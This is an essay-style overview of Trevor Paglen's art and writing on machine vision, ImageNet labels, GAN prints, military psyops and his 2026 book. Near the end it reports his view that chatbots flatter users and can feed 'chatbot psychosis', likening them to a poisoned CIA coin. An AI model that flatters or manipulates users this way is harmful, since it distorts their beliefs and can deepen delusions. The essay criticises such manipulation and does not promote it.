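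Paglen is most persuasive on accuracy. He reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a research database of over 14 million images sorted under nouns, mistook Manet's painting *Olympia* for a burrito. Google's engineers switched off the label "gorilla" after their software applied it to Black people. Paglen thinks criticism of such errors is misguided if it implies that better data would solve the problem. In Texas, a more accurate license plate reader would have led to more fines being collected from people who were already in debt. In the London Review of Books, Hal Foster asked the larger question of how people can challenge power that depends on data they never see.

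### Sight Machine

Paglen's first large attempt to show people what such software does was a concert commissioned by Stanford's Cantor Arts Center. On 14 January 2017 the Kronos Quartet played surrounded by cameras in a vacant shipbuilding warehouse in San Francisco. A rack of computers processed the video with the kinds of algorithms used in self-driving cars, guided missiles and face recognition, and a screen behind the musicians showed the results.

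Paglen rebuilt *Sight Machine* for touring, with about 20 cameras and a custom system that could run many different programs. He told Stoilas that the computer vision had its own score, which he matched to the music. Some of the software estimated the players' age, gender or emotional state. The audience could compare each estimate with the musician it described, which people can rarely do when a shop's cameras assess them.

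According to Phaidon, some of the computers' guesses made the audience giggle. The mood changed during Terry Riley's *One Earth, One People, One Love*, when the screen showed footage of a missile launch and the cross hairs of drone strikes. Paglen was connecting software that guesses a violinist's age with software that selects a target. The connection is fair because both use related techniques, but here the audience got it from his editing, not from anything the computers had detected in the quartet.

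### Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations

For his next works, Paglen trained the software himself. In 2017 he began *Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations*, a series of prints made with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN pairs two neural networks, one that makes images and one that evaluates them.

He begins with a theme, which he calls a corpus, and divides it into categories. *Omens and Portents* includes comets, eclipses, rainbows and black cats. *American Predators* includes wolves, Venus flytraps, drones and Mark Zuckerberg. Another theme is Freud's interpretation of dreams, and another is monsters that have stood for capitalism. He gathers pictures for each category from the internet, magazines and elsewhere, then removes the unsuitable ones, so that every picture filed under "rainbow" contains a rainbow.

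Next he trains a neural network to tell the categories apart. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training software gives it a labelled picture, compares its answer with the label, and changes the weights slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. Over thousands of pictures, the network learns to respond to features that a category's pictures share. For bananas these might be two arcs, a yellow gradient and some brown spots. Paglen calls such features "primitives" and compares them to brush strokes.

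This network becomes the discriminator. The other network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, which at first are just noise. The discriminator gives each picture a confidence score for, say, "comet", and the software adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. This repeats thousands or millions of times, until the generator reliably produces pictures that score well. Paglen picks some of them to print. *Hallucinations* (Paglen, 2020) lists *Vampire*, from the corpus *Monsters of Capitalism*, as a dye sublimation print measuring 60 by 48 inches (152 by 122 cm).

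In a standard GAN, the generator and the discriminator learn together. The generator makes pictures from random numbers, and the discriminator scores pictures from 0 for fake to 1 for real. The discriminator learns to give higher scores to pictures from the training set and lower scores to the generator's pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that score higher. In Paglen's account, the discriminator instead first learns to distinguish comets from cats and then scores how comet-like a drawing is. He told Downey that he was simplifying.

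Under either design, a high score means only that a picture resembles the training set in ways the discriminator can detect. *Venus Flytrap* looks only vaguely like the plant. Paglen criticizes what he calls machine realism, the assumption that the world divides neatly into categories and that a picture labelled "turtle" corresponds straightforwardly to a turtle. He points out that a network trained only on comets and black cats would have to call a plate one or the other, and might choose "comet" because of the plate's ellipses.

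The example clearly shows why a fixed list of categories is a problem, but Paglen's further claim that every product of an AI system lies on a scale of hallucination seems too broad. An engineer can have a system reject anything with a low score, and a program that sorts ripe fruit from unripe can be checked against the fruit. Categories such as dreams and omens are obviously arbitrary because nobody agrees on what belongs in them.

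Viewers can't learn any of this from the prints alone. As with the tapped cables, they need the captions to understand much of the work. When Metro Pictures, Paglen's New York gallery, showed the prints in 2017, Photograph magazine called them blurry and quasi-abstract. A reviewer for The Brooklyn Rail saw "more than one listless face" in the exhibition's opening room, which held government portraits and sunsets, and thought the room would bore visitors who had no guidance.

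### ImageNet Roulette

*ImageNet Roulette* (2019) needed much less explanation. Paglen made it with Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI. People uploaded a photograph of themselves to a website, which returned it with a box around the face and a label such as "flight attendant".

The labels came from ImageNet, whose makers took their vocabulary from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. For each noun, they collected pictures through search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm which pictures matched. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate images. The insults among the labels came from WordNet, since the workers only answered yes or no to a word they were given.

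*Excavating AI*, the essay Crawford and Paglen wrote to accompany the project, explains how the website worked. Leif Ryge of Paglen's studio trained a network only on the pictures and labels in ImageNet's "person" categories, leaving out proper nouns. When a user uploaded a photograph, one program looked for faces and passed any it found to this network, which chose a label. If the program found no face, the network labelled the whole scene.

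The site went viral in September 2019. Ruiz (2019) reported in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that the site labelled an editor at The Verge a "pipe smoker" and applied racist slurs to people of colour. One Black user wrote that every picture he tried returned a racial label, never "doctor" or "parent".

Paglen and Crawford said that the project let the training set "speak for itself", but they had chosen to train the network on ImageNet's categories of people. Most systems described as trained on ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The essay acknowledges that researchers typically used ImageNet for recognising objects. *ImageNet Roulette* therefore showed what the person labels could do, not what software in use was doing. The labels and pictures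 were real, however, and anyone could have trained the same network on them.

### "Excavating AI" and Training Humans

Crawford and Paglen opened the exhibition *Training Humans* at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan on 12 September 2019. Document Journal's *The secret world of images not meant for human eyes* (2019) called it the first major photography exhibition devoted to training images. Their essay, dated a week later, presents their argument.

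In "Excavating AI", Kate Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers and find politics in each. The top layer is the taxonomy, or the arrangement of categories. In ImageNet, "hermaphrodite" was filed under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". The second layer is the individual categories, which treat "debtor" and "apple" as the same sort of thing, although a person's face doesn't show whether they are in debt. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors. The bottom layer is the labelled picture, such as one of a child in sunglasses filed under "failure, loser".

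Crawford and Paglen conclude that there is no neutral position from which to label people, so deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones can't fix the problem. Their best example is *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset IBM made after critics showed that its software often failed on darker-skinned faces. IBM took almost a million photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. Trying to balance the dataset meant taking more measurements of these people, such as skin colour, facial symmetry and skull shape, yet IBM still sorted everyone into two genders.

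Crawford and Paglen's theory is weaker for ordinary objects. They apply it to corn as well as kleptomaniacs, while conceding that "apple" is a fairly uncontroversial noun. The two cases differ because people can agree on the correct label for a mislabeled picture of corn.

### How far the artwork changed ImageNet

On 17 September, five days after the exhibition opened, ImageNet's researchers announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that twelve graduate students reviewed all 2,832 person categories and marked 1,593 as unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive words and 1,155 were words that could offend when misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. Removing the unsafe categories would delete 600,040 images and leave 577,244.

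Paid raters then judged how easily each of the other 1,239 words brought an image to mind. Only 158 categories, with 133,697 images, scored at least 4 out of 5, and the researchers advised people not to train models on the rest. They gave "philanthropist" as an example of an unsuitable word. The category "Bahamian" had a related problem, because most of its images showed people in traditional costume, which search engines had favoured for being distinctive.

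An experiment in the same paper supports Crawford and Paglen. A network trained on 143 of the inoffensive categories scored 89 per cent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, largely because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. A network can therefore be accurate on a label while learning nothing about the people the label supposedly describes. Yang and colleagues also warn that a "safe" label isn't necessarily one that software can or should infer from a photograph.

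Ruiz's headline said that the removal came "after art project reveals its racist bias". The dates make it unlikely that the project caused it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | ImageNet's researchers begin their fairness project |
| January 2019 | They disable downloads of the full database |
| August 2019 | They submit their paper for review |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens |
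| 17 September 2019 | The researchers announce the removals |
| 27 September 2019 | Last day of *ImageNet Roulette* online |
| March 2021 | ImageNet announces that it has removed 2,702 person categories |

The first three dates come from the announcement by Yang and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that they acted first. But Crawford and Paglen confirm part of the account in their essay, which describes pictures of people vanishing from ImageNet in January 2019. They had made a backup before much of the material disappeared. The disappearance is hard to reconcile with their later statement that the team had left ImageNet "as it was" for ten years.

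The artwork may still have affected when the researchers published their summary. They posted it while the paper was awaiting review, in the week when thousands of people were talking about their labels. They didn't mention the artwork, and in a note at the top of the post, which they edited later, they say that they alone initiated and carried out the work. But Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers, in their acknowledgements, so ideas could have passed between the two groups earlier. The artwork turned a technical clean-up into international news, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it with the clean-up itself.

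The final removal went well beyond offensive words. ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 of the original 2,832 person categories, which leaves about 130. In practice the researchers had largely stopped labelling people, which is closer to Crawford and Paglen's position than the 2019 announcement was. The removal did not affect copies that others had already downloaded.

Hand-sorted categories are also less important now. Today's image generators learn mainly from pictures paired with text, much of it from the web. A common method is diffusion, in which software adds noise to a picture and a network learns to remove it, using the text as a guide. Some vision models learn without labels. Meta trained DINOv3, released in August 2025, on 1.7 billion images to produce matching numerical descriptions of different views of the same picture. Paglen wrote in 2016 that neural networks couldn't invent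 their own classes, but a model like this can group similar pictures without a list of nouns. Someone still has to name the groups before software can call a person a nurse or a thief, and web captions are full of their writers' judgements, so the argument about labels still applies.

### The faces on the wall

*Training Humans* had its own consent problem. It showed more than a hundred pictures from JAFFE, a set of facial expressions that ten Japanese women had posed for psychologists in 1996. Michael Lyons, one of the set's creators, objected in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, and nobody asked them about an art exhibition. Some of the pictures also appeared at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. One of the women, by then a professional with a public profile, was shocked to learn that a photograph showing her face was for sale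 on Getty Images. Lyons needed several days to get it taken down.

The Fondazione Prada and the artists maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons answers that it sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their pictures removed, but Lyons points out that consent has to come first. The inconsistency is hard to defend, because *Excavating AI* criticises IBM for using pictures of "unsuspecting people". Crawford and Paglen could have covered the faces, as they had in some of the ImageNet pictures they reproduced in the essay.

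Lyons also disputes the essay's account of JAFFE, which Crawford and Paglen use as their model of how a training set works. They wrote that it was meant to teach machines to recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Lyons explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) that his team made the pictures to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Sixty observers rated every picture for six expressions, and only 25 per cent of the "fear" poses got their highest rating for fear. The accompanying notes warn that expressions are always mixtures.

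Lyons is convincing about the set's origins, although he is defending his own work. But he also says that JAFFE became a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions, and that many of the engineers using it probably knew little about the psychology. Crawford and Paglen's criticism fits some of those later uses, but they wrongly attributed the assumptions to the set's creators.

Lyons wrote in 2020 that neither of them had acknowledged the errors. The journal AI & Society published the essay, almost unchanged, in 2021. Lyons reports that the journal had removed it from its website by that summer. In November it issued *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021). The editor-in-chief had removed the first figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", and had also removed the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose, which the notice describes as "the authors' understanding".

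## Generative AI, psyops and the book How to See Like a Machine

Paglen was still working with training sets in 2020, when he made *They Took the Faces from the Accused and the Dead*. According to Wright (2026), in *When You Gaze Into the AI Slop*, the work collects photographs of prisoners that the US government's standards institute had supplied to face-recognition researchers. As software got better at generating pictures as well as analyzing them, Paglen became more interested in what generated pictures do to people. In December 2024 he told Miller, in *Trevor Paglen on Artificial Intelligence, UFOs, and Mind Control*, that this was the third phase of his career. In the first he had looked at infrastructure such as cables and satellites, and in the second at machines that were also looking at him.

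He told her that the new work uses no machine vision. It draws on stage magic, the CIA's mind-control experiments and military psyops. A psyop, or psychological operation, is a planned effort by a military or government to change what people believe or do.

### The psyops exhibition and the unids

Paglen's exhibition *You've Just Been F\*cked by PSYOPS* ran at Pace Gallery in New York from May to July 2023. The title comes from an unofficial motto of military psyop units, which continues "because physical wounds heal". In his *Abridged Guide* to the exhibition (2023), Paglen says the world is moving from surveillance capitalism to "PSYOPS capitalism", with influence operations everywhere.

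One sculpture, *Palladium Variation #4*, is a mirrored, faceted object 1.8 metres long, inspired by things that armies and intelligence agencies build to fool sensors. Palladium was a CIA system that intercepted a Soviet radar's signal, altered it and sent it back, so that the operator saw an aircraft that wasn't there. Paglen's guide describes Palladium sending a ghost plane towards Havana in late October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. When he retold the story in *Society of the Psyop, Part 3* (2024), he said in a note that his version was "slightly fictionalized" because the exact timing isn't known.

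The exhibition also included photographs of what Paglen calls unids, objects in orbit that nobody has identified. There are about 350. The US Space Force tracks them by radar and publishes data on all but a handful, which are secret. For those, Paglen uses amateur astronomers' observations. He photographs the objects much as he did spy satellites for *The Other Night Sky*, but now with an infrared-sensitive camera.

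He thinks that many unids are debris and that some are decoys, since both American and Russian satellites have been disguised as debris. The only public analysis he knows of is a doctoral dissertation by James Pavur at Oxford. Pavur trained software on the orbits of known satellites and known debris. It correctly classed a disguised Russian satellite as a spacecraft, then rated a significant number of the unids as behaving like spacecraft. However, one correct classification is weak evidence that the software is reliable. If its only categories were "spacecraft" and "debris", it also had the same problem as Paglen's network whose only categories were comets and black cats.

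Paglen went further in *Cardinals*, a series of photographs of unexplained things in the sky that he took in the American West over two decades. Altman Siegel showed it in San Francisco in 2024 and Pace in New York in 2025. New York Art Tours' *Trevor Paglen, ‘Cardinals’ at Pace Gallery* (2025) describes a strange orb near a weapons testing site in Utah, whose origin Paglen may or may not know. Paglen told Miller that "all photos are UFO photos". Many of the titles include the word "undated", as in *Near Windy Hill (undated)*. Leaving out the date prevents viewers from checking the orb against orbital data, as they could with his satellite trails.

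### Richard Doty and Paul Bennewitz

The name *Cardinals* comes from Richard Doty, who ran psyops for the Air Force and claims "cardinals" was the internal word for real UFOs. Paglen interviewed him in 2022 for *Doty*, a 66-minute video in the Pace exhibition, and tells Doty's story in *Society of the Psyop, Part 1* (2024).

In 1979 Doty joined the Air Force's investigations office at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Paul Bennewitz, a military contractor who lived on the base's northern border, had begun seeing odd lights over the restricted range. He photographed them, recorded strange radio signals and decided they came from alien craft. In autumn 1980 he presented his evidence to the Air Force and offered to help repel the aliens. By Paglen's account, he had actually stumbled on a secret NSA programme.

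Doty encouraged Bennewitz's theory when he could have refused to comment. He had recruited William Moore, co-author of a book on the supposed UFO crash at Roswell, by promising him proof of alien contact in return for reports on amateur UFO groups. Moore passed Bennewitz doctored documents about a secret government group that dealt with aliens. In 1981, according to Moore, the Air Force also arranged for Bennewitz to receive a computer that would "decode" the signals. It printed messages such as "THE NUMBER OF OUR CRASHED SAUCERS IS EIGHT". Bennewitz flew his own plane and suspected there was an alien base near the town of Dulce, so the investigators put surplus equipment on a mesa where he would see it from the air.

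Bennewitz came to believe that aliens controlled his wife, and he barricaded himself in his house. In August 1988 he entered hospital after a breakdown. Moore confessed to his part the following summer.

Paglen explains the operation with three principles from a 1988 US Army field manual. The first is that it is easier to keep a person believing something than to change their mind. The second is to make the target more certain of a particular falsehood rather than less certain of the truth. Doty chose his material to suit the person. For the television journalist Linda Moulton Howe, he produced a fake presidential briefing instead of a computer. The third is feedback. Moore reported how Bennewitz reacted, so Doty could give Bennewitz more of whatever had worked best.

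Much of this story comes from Moore and Doty, who both admit to deceiving people. In the video, Doty explains how he invented UFO stories and then insists that UFOs are real. Paglen concedes that there is no good explanation for why the Air Force went to such trouble.

Paglen sees the same loop in social media. A feed shows someone a video, and software measures how long they watch and uses that to choose what comes next. Generative AI can supply the material, so nobody has to forge documents one at a time. Paglen calls today's psyops "cheap, scalable, automated", whereas the ghost planes needed ships and trained crews.

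The comparison works well for methods but less well for aims. Doty wanted one man to believe a particular falsehood, whereas a company that sells advertising usually gains from people's attention, whatever they believe. Its feed may still reinforce a delusion if that keeps someone watching. But Bennewitz already believed in the aliens, and a team worked on him for years, so his breakdown is poor evidence of what a feed does to an average user.

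### The argument of the book

Paglen included the psyop essays in *How to See Like a Machine: Images After AI*, which Verso published on 19 May 2026. Bury (2026) notes in *Trevor Paglen’s New Book Says AI Is Rewriting What Images Do* that most of the book reworks earlier articles and talks, beginning with "Invisible Images". The newest chapter, "Archives of the Future", extends the argument to generative AI.

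Paglen starts from the photograph as an indexical image, one that people take as evidence because light from the scene physically caused it. He knows that photographers have always staged and retouched pictures, but he argues that most people still assumed photographs were evidence. When the Abu Ghraib photographs came out, people argued about who was to blame but agreed that the abuse had happened. Paglen used to cite these photographs to show how little a sharp image settles. He now values the agreement they did produce, because he thinks democracy depends on citizens sharing some facts before they argue about what to do.

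Generative AI makes pictures that look like photographs without using a camera or a real scene. Once such pictures are common, real photographs lose authority too, because viewers can't tell them from fakes by looking. Paglen compares this to superposition in quantum physics, in which a system is in several states at once until someone measures it. The comparison is misleading because light from a scene either made the picture or didn't, and only the viewer's knowledge is uncertain. The change may also be less sudden than he suggests. Collector Daily's *Trevor Paglen, How to See Like a Machine* points out that phone cameras already process the light they capture so heavily that it is hard to say how far the result records anything.

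The next step is what Paglen calls the "indexical flip", when viewers stop assuming that a picture is real and instead assume it is fake until something shows otherwise. He told Waite (2026), in *How to survive the age of AI, fake images and psyops*, that he noticed it in himself in early 2026, while reading Twitter for news just after the United States began air strikes on Iran. He was searching for anything real, rather than spotting the fakes and discarding them.

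This is one man's experience on one platform, though many people will recognise it. It doesn't mean that pictures can no longer serve as evidence, because he was still looking for real ones and expected to find some. The investigative journalist Manisha Ganguly, who interviewed him at Tate Modern on 21 May for Right Click Save's *Images After AI* (2026), described a worse problem, the "liar's dividend", which lets someone dismiss even a well-documented picture of a war crime as fake. Ganguly investigates events in Gaza by combining live-stream cameras with the work of journalists on the ground, so her proof doesn't depend on any single image. Paglen's own work has always combined sources in this way, from the prison near Kabul to the tapped cables.

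Paglen argues that images now work less as representations than as "activations", which trigger a response. He builds on the filmmaker Harun Farocki, who used the term "operational images" for pictures that form part of a control system, such as those that guide a missile. A speed camera, for example, takes a photograph that sets off an automated legal process. Paglen extends the idea to the brain. He asks why anyone would watch 15-second clips of people eating spaghetti, and thinks the clips act on the viewer before conscious thought can intervene.

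The speed camera shows why this is hard to join to the indexical flip. The fine is fair only if the photograph is a true record of a particular car at a particular moment, and a driver can contest the fine by showing that it isn't. The photograph triggers an action because people trust it as evidence. By contrast, The Brooklyn Rail's *Trevor Paglen's How to See Like a Machine* (2026) mentions viral clips of world leaders as Lego figures, made by an Iranian agency, Explosive News, which drew millions of views during the war. Nobody mistakes a Lego figure for a record of a real event, so these clips don't depend on confusion about what is real. They fit Paglen's account of activation better than his account of lost trust.

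*The Treachery of Machine Realism* (Sossamon, 2026) applies the idea to a much graver case, the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and the targeting data still listed it as military. The label led to an attack, as Paglen's theory would predict, but on this account the fatal error was an out-of-date entry, which a paper list could also have contained.

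### Mitchell's paradoxes and other reviews

Two reviews from August 2026 accept most of the book's argument. Hackworth (2026), in *Artist Trevor Paglen’s new book offers timely take on technology’s hijacking* (The Art Newspaper), says that claims which may sound exaggerated feel "grimly irrefutable" by the end. Cothrel (2026), in *Trevor Paglen’s “How To See Like a Machine” Shows and Tells* (Newcity), focuses on what machine vision leaves out. ImageNet's thousands of categories all descend from nine headings, one of them "miscellaneous", and Cothrel compares the loss to the detail that disappears when a file is compressed.

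In September the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell raised harder objections in *Invisible Visual Culture* (2026). He admires Paglen's art but finds paradoxes in the book. Paglen urges readers to learn to see like machines and to "unlearn" seeing like humans. Mitchell asks why anyone should want to, if machines are already training people to do so.

Paglen's interviews from earlier in the year suggest an answer. He told Waite that he wrote the book to help develop a vocabulary for what media have become, and that people can learn to spot the techniques used against them. In this sense, seeing like a machine resembles studying an opponent's methods. That makes the title reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people should unlearn human vision, which they would need in order to notice what the machine had missed.

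Mitchell's second objection concerns René Magritte's painting of an apple with the caption "This is not an apple". Paglen ran it through an object classifier, which drew a box around the fruit and labelled it an apple. Mitchell replies that Google's AI mode understands the painting perfectly well and knows the scholarship on it. One of his students found that ChatGPT also recognised William Blake's line about murdering an infant in its cradle as a metaphor.

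Mitchell is right that the example no longer shows what AI can do, and Paglen admits in his introduction that some of his examples have dated. His economic argument holds up better. He told Miller that an insurer with a camera in someone's kitchen wouldn't care that the meaning of food depends on context. It would want to know that the person ate the doughnut, so that it could raise the premium. An insurer could use a model that can discuss Magritte for the same purpose, because the insurer decides which answers count.

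Mitchell also reads the whole book as hyperbole. Paglen describes manipulation as an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature perceives it, and says that nobody can take it off like a pair of glasses. Yet his art helps people do something close to that. Mitchell thinks Paglen extends his own experience to everyone when he writes "we", and treats the present as a complete break with the history of images. The second criticism needs qualifying, since Bury quotes Paglen saying that activations have existed in every culture, as when people used religious icons in rituals. Paglen considers the technology and its scale new.

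The objection about resistance is the most damaging. Paglen recommends "deliberate inefficiencies", experimentation and often lawbreaking. Mitchell notes that Paglen's work is elegant and precise, and reads his appeal as a call for open government presented as anarchism. Dillon (2026) likewise found few strategies for resistance in *How to See Like a Machine*. Dillon thought the older traditions of icons and talismans might offer some, but that Paglen had not explored them.

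### Paglen's views on AI

Paglen has spoken most about who benefits from AI. In the December 2024 interview he named industry and the police as the most obvious users of machine vision, and called truck drivers the "canaries in coal mines". A camera in the cab films the driver, and if software classifies him as drowsy or eating, the company may fine him or alert a supervisor. At Tate Modern he said that an insurer in the 1960s could have hired someone to sit beside every driver, but that this would have been absurdly inefficient. Automation makes it worthwhile to monitor parts of life that businesses used to leave alone.

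Paglen's fears about manipulation predate the book. Around the time of his 2023 exhibition in Berlin, he told The Berliner that it was "terrifying" to think of AI using data about a person to make media just for them. He grew up surfing, and a surf video on Instagram could hold his attention for ten minutes. In June 2026 he compared chatbots, with their friendly, flattering manner, to a harmless-looking silver dollar that the magician John Mulholland designed for the CIA with a poison spike hidden inside. He also told Waite that "chatbot psychosis", in which people develop delusions while using chatbots, is "very real" and more common than people make out.

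His remarks on more advanced AI are brief and sceptical. In November 2024 he wrote about the "sparks of AGI" that "otherwise reasonable researchers thought they saw in a chatbot". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He was referring to a 2023 paper on GPT-4, a much weaker model than those of late 2026, and compared the researchers' impression to the spell cast by a simple chatbot therapist that Joseph Weizenbaum had programmed decades earlier. In the same essay he listed "the singularity", the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, alongside weather-control machines and space lasers.

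At Tate Modern, Paglen said that society could drift into fascism or "lizard-brain chaos", or try to change its relationship to images. He suggested thinking of social media feeds "as akin to the tobacco industry" and treating their effects on the mind as a serious health matter. This points towards regulation, but he didn't name a law or a regulator. He also said that neuroscientists he works with worry that employers might one day have staff control computers through a helmet that reads brain signals, and that the helmet might detect when someone was thinking about a union.

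When Waite asked whether artists could meaningfully change these systems, Paglen answered, "No." He understands artists who keep their distance from AI. He said his own use of experimental tools is almost a coincidence, since he is drawn to whatever is changing the world.

### The LG Guggenheim Award and recent exhibitions

In March 2026 the electronics company LG and the Guggenheim Museum in New York gave Paglen the LG Guggenheim Award, which comes with $100,000 to spend freely. In a statement printed in Pace Gallery's *Trevor Paglen Selected as the 2026 LG Guggenheim Award Recipient* (2026), the five jurors praised him for helping the public understand opaque technologies while "resisting dominant corporate narratives", and called him one of today's most influential artists. He said the money would help with the high costs of his research, according to the School of the Art Institute of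 Chicago's *Alum Trevor Paglen Wins 2026 LG Guggenheim Award*.

LG, the prize's sponsor, is an odd match for that praise. Its head of brand linked the prize to the company's progress in AI, and one juror's curatorial post at the Guggenheim is named after LG. LG also makes refrigerators and washing machines, which Paglen listed in 2024 among the household devices that might one day influence their owners.

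The award included a lecture-performance at the Guggenheim, "The Lizard People Are Here!". *Trevor Paglen wins $100,000 LG Guggenheim Award* (Yan, 2026) announced it for 18 May, the day before the book came out. The title plays on the conspiracy theory that reptiles secretly rule the world. Paglen also used the joke in his lecture at Tate Modern that week, arguing that images that prey on people's "lizard brains" are gradually turning them into lizard people.

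Curators have continued to show the earlier work beside the new. In 2025 the Jeu de Paume in Paris included him in *The World Through AI*, and in 2026 his San Francisco gallery, Jessica Silverman, held *The Horizon Waved, and Nothing Was Certain*, a show covering twenty years of his work. He was due to co-curate Zero 10, a section for digital art at the Art Basel fair. He made *Voyager* for *Strange Rules*, a group exhibition in Venice from May to November 2026. Pace Gallery lists the work's parts as an isolation booth, headphones, hypnotic audio scripts, pulse sensors and biofeedback software.
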